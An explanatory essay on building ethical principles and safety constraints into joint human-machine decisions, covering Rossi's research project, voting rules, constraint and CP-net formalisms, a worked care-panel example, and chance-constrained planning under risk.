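# Building ethical principles and safety constraints into joint decisions by humans and machines

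## What a joint human-machine decision is and what the original proposal claimed

A hybrid collective decision system is a procedure by which a group of people and machines reaches one decision. From 2015 to 2018 the computer scientist Francesca Rossi led a research project on how to build moral values and safety limits into such procedures. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) set out the project's plan in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*. They expected that people and machines would often have to agree on decisions in areas such as driving, assistive technology and health care, and they argued that both the machines and the decision procedure should follow ethical principles.

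*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) defines collective decision-making as a group making a choice or solving a problem by combining individual opinions. This definition is harder to apply when the group includes a machine, because the machine's output might count as another opinion, as information for the people who decide, or as help in getting those people to agree.

### Adviser, mediator or member

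Early research on AI-assisted decisions mostly concerned machines that advise people. Such a machine supplies recommendations, reasons or safeguards, and people keep the final authority, according to *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). Company boards have begun to use machines as advisers. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, for planning agendas and analysis before meetings. Such an adviser may heavily influence a decision, but the directors can ignore it without breaking any rule of the procedure.

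A mediator helps the members agree and has no vote. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a mediator that writes statements a divided group might accept as its common position. *Habermolt* (2026) recounts that the machine did better than human mediators in preference ratings in a large British study. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers having a human facilitator edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them, and having the machine do the whole job where no human mediator is available.

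A machine is a member of a group when its preferences or judgments count toward the joint decision alongside those of the people. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians and language models in such groups. They took 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians for 2,133 written medical cases, gave the same cases to five language models, and merged the answers into one ranked list per case. A diagnosis's score depended on its place in each contributor's list, with second place worth half as much as first and third place a third as much, and on the contributor's weight. All the physicians shared one weight, each model had its own, and the weights reflected accuracy on a separate portion of the cases. The mixed groups diagnosed more accurately than groups of only physicians or only models. However, the method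 rewards only accuracy and contains no ethical principle.

At least one machine also has a vote on a real board. In *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented an AI system named SKAI as an independent director with voting rights. The head of the fund's management board said that technology and people were "starting to make decisions together". In the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the system's role looks more like an adviser's. It reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75 per cent, to 721 billion tenge. The fund's chief executive maintains that SKAI "voted on all the items", as Birchall notes, while the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. SKAI remains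 on the board as a pilot.

Some people distinguish members from advisers by responsibility. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), one participant argued that an AI system should not count as a team member because members, unlike consultants, must answer for the team's decision, and an AI system cannot take responsibility for what it says. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ similarly told Birchall that the law cannot hold a bot personally responsible. On this view SKAI is not a member, whatever its voting rights. If membership is instead defined by influence on the outcome, SKAI is a member, but whether it should be one remains open.

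### Preferences and aggregation rules

A preference is a ranking of options. People can express it by comparing two options at a time, or by giving each option a number, as when they rate films with stars. The ranking may contain ties, and it may leave some pairs of options uncompared. In choice theory, rationality mainly requires transitivity, which means that anyone who ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* also ranks *a* above *c*. A machine's "preference" can simply mean the ranking that its software computes.

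An aggregation rule turns the members' preferences into one collective choice. Let *X* be the set of options and let *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ be the rankings of the *n* members. The rule is then a function *F* that takes these rankings and returns one option:

*F*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ) = *x*, where *x* belongs to *X*.

Plurality voting returns the option that the most members rank first. The Borda rule uses each member's whole ranking. With *m* options, a first place earns *m* − 1 points, a second place *m* − 2, and so on down to zero, and the option with the highest total wins. Some rules return a full collective ranking instead of a single option.

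Theorists compare such rules by their properties. For example, no single member should be able to dictate the result, nobody should gain by misreporting a preference, and the group should respect a unanimous preference. In her lecture slides *Moral Preferences*, Rossi lists these properties among others and observes that none of them refers to morality or ethics, adding that "rationality does not imply morality".

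Unanimity, for example, requires that if every member ranks *x* above *y*, the group does not choose *y* while *x* is available. Suppose that everyone on a hospital committee ranks the cheapest therapy first, and that the patient is not on the committee. Any rule that satisfies unanimity must select the cheapest therapy, however badly it serves the patient. By the usual standards the rule has worked perfectly, since every member got their first choice. Nobody's ranking reflected the harm to the patient, so no method of combining the rankings could have taken it into account. Risk can be left out in the same way, because members may rank outcomes as though everything will go to plan, and a ranking of outcomes sets no limit on the probability of an accident.

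Ethics will sometimes enter a joint decision through the ballots, because decent people have decent preferences, but people often keep what they want apart from what they think they may do. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, mention a person on a doctor's diet who still has their own tastes in food, and a driver who would like to get home sooner than the speed limit allows. They give moral values and rules priority over preferences instead of weighing them as further preferences. In a group, a decision with several parts can also violate a principle that every member's ballot respects.

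### A constructed example: the care panel

In a hypothetical case, a care panel must decide whether to treat a patient with surgery or a drug, whether the patient should recover at home or on a ward, and whether to monitor the patient. The panel consists of a clinician, the patient's representative and a diagnostic machine. Its only constraint is that the patient must not recover from surgery at home without monitoring. Each member submits a first-choice plan.

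| Member | Treatment | Place | Monitoring | Why the ballot obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | surgery | home | monitored | there is monitoring |
| Patient's representative | drug | home | unmonitored | there is no surgery |
| Machine | surgery | ward | unmonitored | the patient is not at home |

Three choices with two answers each make eight possible plans, and the rule forbids one of them. How the panel combines the ballots determines whether its joint decision obeys the rule.

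The rule is a safety constraint, a limit on outcomes or risk that the decision must respect whatever the members prefer. It is also a hard constraint, which means that a plan either meets it or is ruled out. A soft constraint, such as "keep the patient close to family", can be met to different degrees and outweighed by other considerations. An ethical principle is an explicit statement of which actions are forbidden, required or better than others on moral grounds. For example, the panel might adopt a principle against choosing a therapy for its price alone. A moral value is something a member considers good, whether or not they have written it down as a rule. The representative's wish for a plan without monitoring, for instance, could come from concern for the patient's privacy.

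The machine on this panel is a member because its vote counts toward the decision. If it were an adviser, it would submit its plan to the clinician and the representative, who would decide between themselves. If it were a mediator, it would look for a plan that both of them could accept instead of submitting its own.

### The project and its plan

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded the project. According to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute selected 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants in 2015 and planned to give them about 7 million dollars from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project for up to three years of work. Rossi, then at the University of Padova, was to receive 275,000 dollars, according to the institute's grant record, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective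 Decision Making Systems*.

Rossi worked on reasoning about constraints and preferences and on the computational study of voting, and Kristen Brent Venable of Tulane University worked in much the same area. Joshua Greene of Harvard studied the psychology and neuroscience of moral judgment, and John Tasioulas of King's College London worked on moral philosophy and human rights. Brian Williams of MIT worked on robotics, including space robotics, and on scheduling under uncertainty. The project took one of its models from his field. Planners of space missions already schedule activities to withstand malfunctions, and the five researchers thought similar techniques might handle ethical limits.

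Greene and colleagues proposed replacing preference aggregation with an operation they called fusion. Each machine would have an explicit representation of moral values and ethical principles, and an engine for reasoning about them. Basic ethical "laws" would be hard constraints. The rest of common-sense morality would be constraints with priorities, some of them dependent on context, and a further component would resolve conflicts between them. Because outcomes are uncertain, the system would also keep the probability of breaking a law below a stated bound. Fusion would then combine the members' preferences so that they could not override the principles or the safety constraints. Greene and colleagues wanted to adapt existing formal languages for constraints and preferences. The grant's technical abstract adds the aims of learning ethical principles and predicting violations of them.

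The original proposal acknowledged that the ethics would be hard. Rules about duties are easy to implement but may be rigid, calculations of good and bad consequences may contain errors, and training a machine in virtue requires a standard that nobody knows how to state. As one example strategy, the proposal suggested borrowing from the human brain, which it described as producing both a rule-based response and a cost-benefit response to a dilemma and then judging which to rely on. In a group, some machines could apply simple rules while others made limited calculations of costs and benefits, and a weighting of their verdicts would determine what the group does.

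Greene and colleagues left open whether the principles of a joint decision should enter as the preferences of an extra "dummy" agent or in some different form. If a principle is simply another voter, the other members can outvote it. Making it a hard constraint prevents this, but the constraint then holds even in cases that its writers failed to foresee. Greene and colleagues, following Aristotle, thought that a good judge would correct the rule in such cases.

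The five-page paper of 2016 sets out a plan and reports no experiment, theorem or working system. It was among the winners of a competition for "Blue Sky" ideas at that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Rossi's summary in *Great Innovative Idea* (Wright, 2016) begins "We intend to model both ethical principles and safety constraints". The project led to further work, though not all of it concerned groups that vote. In her progress slides, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, Rossi names self-driving cars and crowd-sourced navigation as the scenarios under study, and for a central system that controls many vehicles she notes "Game theory rather than voting theory". In December 2018 Rossi and Mattei called the 2016 proposal "an initial overall approach" and asked how to move from it to concrete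 processes and mechanisms for teams of humans and machines. The summary of a later project, *Small Modeling and Learning Ethical Principles for Group Decision Support Systems*, still refers to a "current lack of principled, formal approaches".

### Four claims without a test

The abstract of the 2016 paper makes four claims for ethical principles that people and machines share. The grant's project summary contains nearly identical sentences, so the claims were reasons for doing the research, not findings from it.

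One claim is that people would accept and trust machines more if the machines behaved as ethically as humans in the same environment. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, a paper from the same project, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) apply this to medicine. They write that doctors agree to the Hippocratic oath and would not trust suggestions from an artificial agent that does not follow the oath's principles. This is plausible, but they cite no survey of doctors and no experiment. The claim also assumes that a machine with good principles will behave well. A colleague sees what a machine does and perhaps what its makers say about it, but a machine can have excellent principles and apply them badly, in which case more trust would be harmful. Trust is worth having when it is warranted, meaning that it matches how reliably the system does what people trust it to do.

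The authors also claim that principles would make it easier for machines to determine their actions. On the care panel, the rule helps a little by removing one of the eight plans. But the body of the paper gives a reason to doubt the claim. "Don't lie" doesn't tell a machine which movements to make, so the machine must first recognise which acts of communication would be lies. Greene and colleagues conclude that fully implementing any of the three ethical approaches seems to require something like general intelligence. The panel's rule is easy to apply only because somebody has already labelled each plan as surgery or drug, home or ward, monitored or unmonitored.

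Shared principles are also supposed to let machines explain their behaviour in terms that people understand. Greene and colleagues go further, claiming that a machine without an internal representation of values and principles could not explain its behaviour to others at all. An explanation is faithful only if it states the reasons that actually produced the decision, and using moral vocabulary does not guarantee that. A reason such as "nobody would be watching the patient after the operation" is easier to follow than a list of numerical weights, but it may have played no part in the decision.

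The last claim is that shared values and principles would make it easier to reach consensus or compromise. Consensus means that every member accepts the outcome as the group's decision, while compromise means that members give up part of what they wanted so that the group can decide. Shared principles do remove some options from dispute, but how much this helps depends on how much members still disagree about the remaining options. All three members of the care panel respect the rule, but seven plans are still permissible, and each member has asked for a different one.

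## Writing ethical principles as constraints and priorities

Before a machine can apply an ethical principle, someone has to write it in a form that a program can check. Loreggia and colleagues considered hard constraints, soft constraints and CP-nets as formal languages for this purpose. Each can express moral distinctions that the others cannot express, so the choice of language partly determines what the principle means.

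### Hard constraints

A constraint problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints that exclude certain combinations of values. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. For the care panel, the variables are treatment, place and monitoring, each with two possible values. The only constraint is the safety rule against unmonitored recovery at home after surgery. It excludes one of the eight possible plans, so the other seven are solutions.

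Duty-based ethics sorts actions into permissible, impermissible and obligatory. Loreggia and colleagues treat an action as a complete set of values and define all three categories in terms of solutions. An action is permissible if it is one of several solutions, impermissible if it breaks at least one constraint, and obligatory if it is the only solution. The panel therefore has seven permissible plans, one impermissible plan and no obligatory plan. If the patient is allergic to the drug and the ward has no free bed, surgery at home with monitoring becomes obligatory because it is the only solution left.

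This obligation comes partly from the safety rule and partly from an allergy and a shortage of beds. The constraint problem doesn't distinguish moral limits from physical ones, so the solution is the same even if the hospital could have freed a bed and chose not to.

Writing principles as constraints also loses the reasons behind the rules. One of Kant's tests for right action is whether everyone could act on the same principle. Loreggia and colleagues concede that such criteria are far from a list of forbidden combinations of variable values, and they suggest writing a separate constraint problem for each domain. Such a list records the verdicts someone reached by applying the test, so it doesn't help in a domain where nobody has applied it. Hard constraints also have no degrees, so a trivial breach makes a plan impermissible just as a grave one does.

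### Soft constraints

A soft constraint gives each combination of values a score instead of a yes or no. The scores come from a preference structure, written ⟨*A*, +, ×, **0**, **1**⟩, where *A* is the set of possible scores, **0** is the worst and **1** is the best. The operation + compares scores, and × combines the scores that an option receives from different constraints into one overall score. Neither symbol has its ordinary arithmetic meaning. A score *b* is at least as good as *a* exactly when *a* + *b* = *b*. Changing the structure changes how the constraints combine.

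| Version | Scores | Comparing (+) | Combining (×) | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | false, true | or | and | false | true |
| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | maximum | minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted | costs from 0 to ∞ | minimum | sum | ∞ | 0 |

The fuzzy version judges an option by its worst score, while the weighted version adds up its costs, so they can rank the same options differently. Suppose the care panel has three soft constraints, on the patient's health, privacy and closeness to family, and gives two plans the invented scores below. The panel assigns a cost of 10 to a complete failure and proportionally less to a partial one, so a score of 0.3 becomes a cost of 7.

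| Plan | Health | Privacy | Family | Worst score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, home, monitored | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Drug, ward, unmonitored | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 |

The fuzzy version ranks the drug on the ward first because its worst score is higher. The weighted version ranks surgery at home first because the good results for health and family outweigh the loss of privacy. The two versions reflect different answers to the moral question of whether benefits of one kind can make up for a serious loss of another, and neither result is a mistake.

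Loreggia and colleagues match weighted constraints to utilitarianism, the outcome-based theory that people should maximise total utility, because maximising utility can easily be restated as minimising cost. They think fuzzy constraints better represent the view that one ethical violation should affect how the whole option is judged, and they recommend them for safety-critical uses. However, outcome-based theories can combine scores in different ways. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) surveyed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and listed maximin, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad, separately from utilitarianism. They also criticised papers that refer to deontology or consequentialism without specifying a version, including the 2016 proposal by Greene and colleagues.

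The weighted version requires someone to put health, privacy and family on a single scale, but some moral theories only rank actions, without measuring them. It also lets enough small advantages outweigh a serious wrong, unless the wrong carries an infinite penalty, which turns the soft constraint back into a hard one. The fuzzy version avoids this but ignores most of the information. For example, if the drug's health score rose from 0.6 to 1.0, the plan's overall score would still be 0.5.

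In both versions, satisfying an additional constraint never improves a plan's overall score, so a good deed can avoid a penalty but cannot earn credit. Loreggia and colleagues regard this property as open to discussion in ethics. Greene and colleagues mention an extended formalism with both positive and negative scores, which would be closer to ordinary moral judgment if people do think that kindness can make up for a minor wrong.

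### CP-nets

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score them. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a compact list of such comparisons, each holding "all else equal". For every variable, its author names the parent variables that affect the preference and then ranks the variable's values for each combination of parent values. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, illustrate the method with a dinner in which the main course determines the preferred soup and the soup determines the preferred wine. A CP-net for the care panel can have the same structure:

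- Surgery is better than the drug.
- After surgery, the ward is better than home. With the drug, home is better than the ward.
- At home, monitoring is better than none. On the ward, no monitoring is better.

A worsening flip changes one variable to a less preferred value and leaves the others alone. One option is better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the better option to the worse one. For the panel, these chains produce the following order, from best to worst:

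1. surgery, ward, unmonitored
2. surgery, ward, monitored
3. surgery, home, monitored
4. surgery, home, unmonitored; and drug, home, monitored (no order between these two)
5. drug, home, unmonitored
6. drug, ward, unmonitored
7. drug, ward, monitored

The two plans in fourth place have no order between them because no chain of flips connects them. Surgery at home without monitoring violates the preferences about place and monitoring. The drug at home with monitoring violates only the preference about treatment, but treatment is the parent of place. Boutilier and colleagues show that violating a parent's preference is worse than violating a child's, although a CP-net may not determine whether it is worse than two violations lower down. Treatment has priority over place because the preference about place depends on the treatment, although the panel never stated this priority.

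The order also ranks the forbidden plan above three permissible ones, because the statement that surgery is better than the drug, all else equal, applies even to a patient at home without monitoring. Rearranging the CP-net would fix this only if the panel adopted a much broader principle than the one it accepted. If the dependencies contain no cycle, at least one variable has no parent, and the preference about that variable holds in every situation. To put the forbidden plan last, the panel would therefore need an unconditional preference against one of the plan's three parts, such as always preferring monitoring, even for a patient who takes the drug on a ward. This is an instance of a general limit that Loreggia and colleagues point out: CP-nets cannot represent every partial order of options, whereas soft constraints can.

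Finding the best option in a CP-net without cycles is easy. A program goes through the variables, parents before children, and gives each one its most preferred value. For the panel this takes three steps, and in general the time grows in proportion to the number of variables. Comparing two options can be much harder, because the program must look for a chain of flips between them. If every variable has two values and the dependencies form a tree, the time grows with the square of the number of variables. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for some other CP-nets without cycles, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) proves that comparison is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets that may contain cycles, which computer scientists believe to be harder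 still.

Loreggia and colleagues worry that in an emergency, a machine may have two catastrophic options and little time to compare them. Sometimes it is enough to find an order for the two options that does not contradict the stated preferences, which a program can do quickly in a CP-net without cycles. But this order may not reflect any preference, so it is a weak basis for choosing between two catastrophes.

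Cycles can also make a set of principles contradictory. For example, a ward might prefer a nurse in the room exactly when relatives are visiting, and prefer relatives to visit exactly when no nurse is in the room. Each preference is reasonable by itself, but under both together, a series of improvements from any situation leads back to that situation, which would then be better than itself. Goldsmith and colleagues give a CP-net with this structure as an example of inconsistency, and show that detecting inconsistency is as hard as comparing options.

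CP-nets suit context-dependent principles and moral theories that rank actions without measuring how good each one is. They can represent duties if an obligation means that a situation in which people comply is better than an otherwise identical one in which they don't. They cannot express how much better it is, and they contain no absolute prohibitions, so a panel could keep its safety rule as a hard constraint alongside the CP-net. This slows the search for the best option, since Boutilier and colleagues note that searching under general constraints involves difficult comparisons between options.

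### Why virtue fits poorly

Virtue ethics bases right action on good character. In Aristotle's tradition, as Greene and colleagues describe it, virtue is a set of acquired dispositions that neither rules nor a commitment to good consequences can adequately summarise. A virtuous clinician notices that a patient who says "whatever you think best" is frightened, and slows down. Part of the clinician's skill is noticing that fear matters, even though nobody on the panel had listed it as a variable. All three formal languages need the variables listed in advance. They also assess plans, while virtue is a quality of the person who chooses and carries them out.

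Woodgate and Ajmeri list three applied frameworks and one algorithm that draw on virtue ethics. A designer could add a variable for honesty or compassion. But a variable for honesty would produce a rule or a score about honest behaviour, and according to virtue ethics, following such a rule is not the same as being honest.

### When the rule is wrong or silent

Greene and colleagues identify two ways a good set of rules can fail. Applying a rule strictly may produce an unacceptable result, often because it violates some other rule. Or the rules may not cover a situation because their writers did not foresee it.

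The care panel's rule can fail by being too strict or too permissive. Suppose a patient is recovering at home from surgery when the monitor breaks, and the patient's daughter, an intensive-care nurse, is at the bedside. The rule forbids this arrangement, so the frail patient would have to return to hospital in the middle of the night. Now suppose someone offers the patient a room in a recovery hotel, which is neither home nor a ward. The rule does not cover hotels. If a programmer adds "hotel" to the domain and changes nothing else, unmonitored recovery there counts as a solution and is therefore permissible, even though no one has judged it safe.

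CP-nets can better handle cases that the rules don't cover. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) describes a town whose mayor has expressly allowed residents to keep cats or not, but has made no rule about bobcats. The CP-net represents having a cat and not having one as equally good, but having a bobcat and not having one as incomparable, because no statement compares them. A program can therefore tell an explicit permission from a gap in the rules, and could refer the gap to a person.

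When a rule gives an unacceptable result, one remedy is to set priorities among the rules. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), one rule forbids killing a dog called Fido, and another requires killing him if he is attacking a child. Lawyers usually let the more specific rule override the general one. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) achieves this by giving each rule a weight and counting weighted violations. If several situations are compatible with a decision, the method assumes the one with the most serious violations, on the grounds that the best case would be unrealistic and an average would wrongly treat all the situations as equally likely. When many rules interact, though, someone still has to choose weights that reflect the intended priorities.

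### Rules for what to do after a breach

A contrary-to-duty rule states what someone ought to do after breaking another rule. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to make sure that someone places an order. Hospitals need many such rules. For instance, if a patient does go home from surgery without monitoring, a nurse should telephone every few hours. Hard constraints can't express a preference for calling the patient over forgetting about them, because the first breach already makes both plans impermissible.

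Standard deontic logic, the traditional logic of obligation, has a similar problem. It treats something as obligatory only if it is true in every perfect world, one where everyone does all that they ought to do. Calegari and colleagues describe an imaginary town that forbids dogs, requires a fence around any house with a dog, and forbids fences elsewhere. A perfect world has no dogs and therefore no fences, so the logic cannot make fences obligatory for people who have dogs anyway.

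Calegari and colleagues solve this with a CP-net. Having no dog is better than having one. With a dog, a fence is better than no fence, and without a dog, no fence is better. The resulting order is:

no dog, no fence ≻ no dog, fence ≻ dog, fence ≻ dog, no fence

where ≻ means "is better than". An owner who builds the fence improves the situation but would have done better not to get the dog. Weighted violations produce the same result, since breaking both the original rule and the repair rule always costs more than breaking only the original rule, whatever positive weights they have. Some logicians have tried to solve the problem by assigning the two duties to different times. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) points out that this cannot work for every version, citing one about dogs and warning signs.

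However, a rule can be translated into a CP-net in several ways that are not equivalent. In the simplified language that Calegari and colleagues use, each obligation concerns a single fact under stated conditions. The care panel can turn its prohibition into "after surgery at home, monitor", "after surgery without monitoring, use the ward", or "at home without monitoring, use the drug". These three rules are equivalent as hard constraints, because each excludes exactly the same plan, but they differ as preferences, because a different change counts as an improvement under each. If the panel adopts all three, every variable depends on the other two. The CP-net then has cycles, so it loses the guarantee of consistency that an acyclic CP-net has.

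### When people accept rule-breaking

Priorities and repair rules help with exceptions that somebody has anticipated, but people also recognise exceptions that nobody has written down. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) examines how they do so, using the question of when it is acceptable to jump a queue. The researchers kept the answers of the 301 online participants, out of 407, who passed an attention check. Each participant saw one of three settings: a deli with 12 scenarios, a bathroom with 7 or an airport security line with 6. The deli scenarios include a customer who wants to replace a dropped spoon, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and someone who simply wants a sandwich.

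Participants judged each case by answering yes or no. They also rated how much better or worse off the queue-jumper and various people in the queue would be, on a scale from −50 to +50, and how everyone would fare if all people in that situation jumped the queue. Half gave their ratings before their judgments and half afterwards, but the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios.

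Participants' judgments about jumping the queue varied by degrees from case to case. A rule of "never jump the queue" would have led them to reject every case, and a rule with one exception should have produced two clear groups of cases. Awad and colleagues tested an exception for people who don't want the queue's main service, such as buying food at the deli, and found that it did not explain the pattern. Of all the ratings, the one about everybody doing the same correlated most strongly with the judgments. The benefit to the queue-jumper appeared to have no influence.

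Awad and colleagues extended CP-nets to SEP-nets to represent these results. SEP-nets have three kinds of variables. Scenario variables describe the situation, evaluation variables contain estimates of its effects, and preference variables contain the judgment. A preference can depend directly on the scenario, as when someone rejects all queue-jumping at airports, or it can depend on the estimated effects. The evidence for direct dependence is weak. Judgments about the airport differed from those about the other two settings, but each setting had its own list of reasons for jumping the queue, and those reasons may explain the difference. The researchers built their SEP-net from the survey data and did not test its predictions on new cases.

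The study describes what people consider acceptable, which may not be what is right. It is still useful to designers, because a care panel faced with an exception nobody foresaw can ask, "What if everyone in this situation did it?" In the case of the broken monitor, this would mean letting patients stay at home whenever an intensive-care nurse is at the bedside, and the panel might well accept that policy. A machine could apply the same test, but it would need reliable estimates of the consequences.

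### When no option is left

Several reasonable hard constraints can together exclude every plan. Suppose the care panel adds three rules to its original one. It will not monitor a patient who refuses, admit anyone to the ward during an outbreak of infection, or prescribe a drug the hospital has not approved. If the patient refuses monitoring, the ward has an outbreak and the drug is not approved, the new rules leave only surgery at home without monitoring, which the original rule forbids.

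Every plan is now impermissible and none is obligatory under the definitions that Loreggia and colleagues use. A program that searches for a solution will correctly find none, but the patient still needs treatment. The panel has to break one of its four rules, and dropping any one of them leaves exactly one permissible plan.

| Rule that gives way | Plan that remains |
|---|---|
| No unmonitored recovery at home after surgery | surgery, home, unmonitored |
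| No monitoring against the patient's wishes | surgery, home, monitored |
| No admissions during an outbreak | surgery, ward, unmonitored |
| No unapproved drugs | drug, home, unmonitored |

Greene and colleagues wanted a conflict-resolution engine to handle such cases. The engine needs an order of importance, but a simple ranking of the rules may not be enough. Suppose the panel assigns a weight to breaking each rule: 10 for the original safety rule, 8 for the outbreak rule, 5 for the patient's refusal and 3 for the rule about unapproved drugs. It would then choose the drug. Now suppose the drug also breaks a fifth rule, with a weight of 3, against starting a treatment that the pharmacy may be unable to supply for the full course. If the panel adds up the weights, the drug totals 6 and monitoring the patient against their wishes totals 5, so the panel overrides the refusal. If more important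 rules always come first, the panel still chooses the drug, because both rules it breaks rank below the patient's refusal.

A ranking of ethical rules has to settle which rule matters most and whether several minor breaches can outweigh a major one. It should also include duties to make amends when a rule is broken. For example, a panel that overrides a patient's refusal of monitoring should at least tell the patient and remove the device as soon as it can. Rules that can give way to each other are not strictly hard constraints. If a panel wants some rule never to give way, it has to accept that it may sometimes have no permissible plan.

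### Recognising harm

All of these methods depend on someone having labelled the facts, an objection Greene and colleagues themselves raised to rules such as "don't lie". The similar difficulty of recognising harm may help explain why Woodgate and Ajmeri found one applied framework for "do no harm" and seven for utilitarianism, although they suggest the reason is that utilitarianism is better known.

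The language models of 2025 and 2026 have considerably weakened this objection for written cases. A model can read a discharge note and determine whether the plan leaves a patient alone after an operation, even if nobody has defined "alone". The language models in the diagnostic study by Zöller and colleagues also worked from written cases. A care panel could have a language model fill in the values for treatment, place and monitoring, and have an ordinary constraint solver apply the rule. The members could check the values before voting.

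The objection then concerns errors. If the model counts a sleeping relative as monitoring, the solver will approve the forbidden plan and report no breach. The model also relies on the note, which may omit the fact that matters. "Harm" is harder to label than "monitored". Researchers can usually check a model's diagnosis against a correct answer, but people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a camera in the bedroom harms the patient. If the model labels the camera harmless, it makes part of the moral decision before the panel applies its rule.

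A panel could instead drop the formal rules and ask the language model directly whether a plan is ethical. In 2017, Loreggia and colleagues objected that a system with learned ethics might be unable to explain its judgments and that it would reproduce any bias in its training data. Awad and colleagues add that a learned system is likely to fail on exceptions that differ greatly from its examples. Today's models readily produce explanations, which partly answers the first objection, but the reasons in those explanations may not be the ones that produced the judgment. With a separate written rule, the panel's members can at least see which label led to the result and dispute that label.

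## Limiting the risk of breaking a rule

So far the care panel has judged its plans as if they always went as intended. In practice, a home monitor can fail, a crowded ward may send a patient home early, and a patient who starts on the drug may need surgery later. Any of these could leave someone unmonitored at home after an operation, which the panel's safety rule forbids. If the panel reads the rule as banning any plan that could lead to this, it has to reject every plan.

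*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes the same difficulty for aircraft and spacecraft. Zero risk is often unattainable because there is usually some chance of a disturbance large enough to push a vehicle out of the permitted region. But the shortest route tends to run along the edge of a no-fly zone, so a planner that ignores disturbances picks a route on which a slight gust can push the aircraft into the zone.

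### A limit on probability

A chance constraint limits the probability of breaking a rule:

P(rule broken) ≤ Δ

Here Δ is a number between 0 and 1 that a person chooses. If a plan must meet several conditions *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ, the constraint covers them jointly, so that P(*C*₁ and … and *C*ₙ) ≥ 1 − Δ.

One plan can have several such limits. In an example from Ono and colleagues, a passenger flies a small automated aircraft from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts and wants to see a scenic area on the way. The passenger accepts a 1 per cent risk of missing these goals but only a 0.0001 per cent risk of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. Greene and colleagues planned to use this kind of limit for their ethical laws.

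Planning programs more often handle risk by multiplying a large penalty for breaking a rule by the probability of breaking it, then subtracting the result from the plan's benefit. Suppose the penalty is 500 points. A cautious plan with a benefit of 10 and a 1 per cent risk scores 10 − 5 = 5, while a bold plan with a benefit of 100 and a 10 per cent risk scores 100 − 50 = 50, so the program chooses the bold plan. Raising the penalty to 2,000 reverses the choice, but if the bold plan's benefit rises to 1,000, the program chooses it again. A chance constraint that limits the risk to 5 per cent excludes the bold plan whatever its benefit.

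Unlike the penalty, the chance constraint does not distinguish between plans that meet its limit. Under a 5 per cent limit, the program may choose a plan with a 4.9 per cent risk over one with a 0.1 per cent risk for a trivial gain. The constraint also counts an hour without monitoring and a week without it as the same breach. A panel can avoid both problems by setting a limit and also penalising the risk that remains below it.

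### Dividing the risk among the steps

When a plan has many uncertain steps, the probability that at least one of them breaks a rule is hard to calculate. Williams's group at MIT avoids the calculation by using Boole's inequality, which states that this probability is at most the sum of the steps' separate risks. The planner gives each step *i* a share δᵢ of the permitted risk Δ, and the shares add up to no more than Δ. If every step stays within its share, the whole plan meets the limit.

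For example, the care panel sets a 5 per cent limit on the risk that a patient goes unmonitored at home after surgery. The monitor has a 1 per cent risk of failing on the first evening and a 2 per cent risk on each of the two nights that follow. These risks add up to 5 per cent, so the plan is acceptable. The exact risk depends on how the failures are related:

| Relation between the failures | Risk for the whole plan |
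|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 5 per cent |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 4.92 per cent |
| They overlap as much as possible | 2 per cent |

The panel doesn't need to know which row is true, because the sum is never lower than the real risk, though it can be higher. If one faulty battery causes all the failures, a 4 per cent limit would exclude this plan even though its real risk is 2 per cent. Ono and colleagues think that failures in practical problems are usually closer to independent. With a 1 per cent limit and independent failures, the real risk is about 0.99 per cent, so the method leaves very little of the permitted risk unused.

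Whether a plan is allowed also depends on how the planner divides the risk. Three equal shares of 1.67 per cent would rule out the panel's plan, because each night needs 2 per cent. The first evening needs only 1 per cent, so the planner can split its unused 0.67 percentage points between the two nights, which gives each enough. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) uses a similar procedure for robot arms and other complex machines, moving risk from points on the path that don't need it to points that exceed their share.

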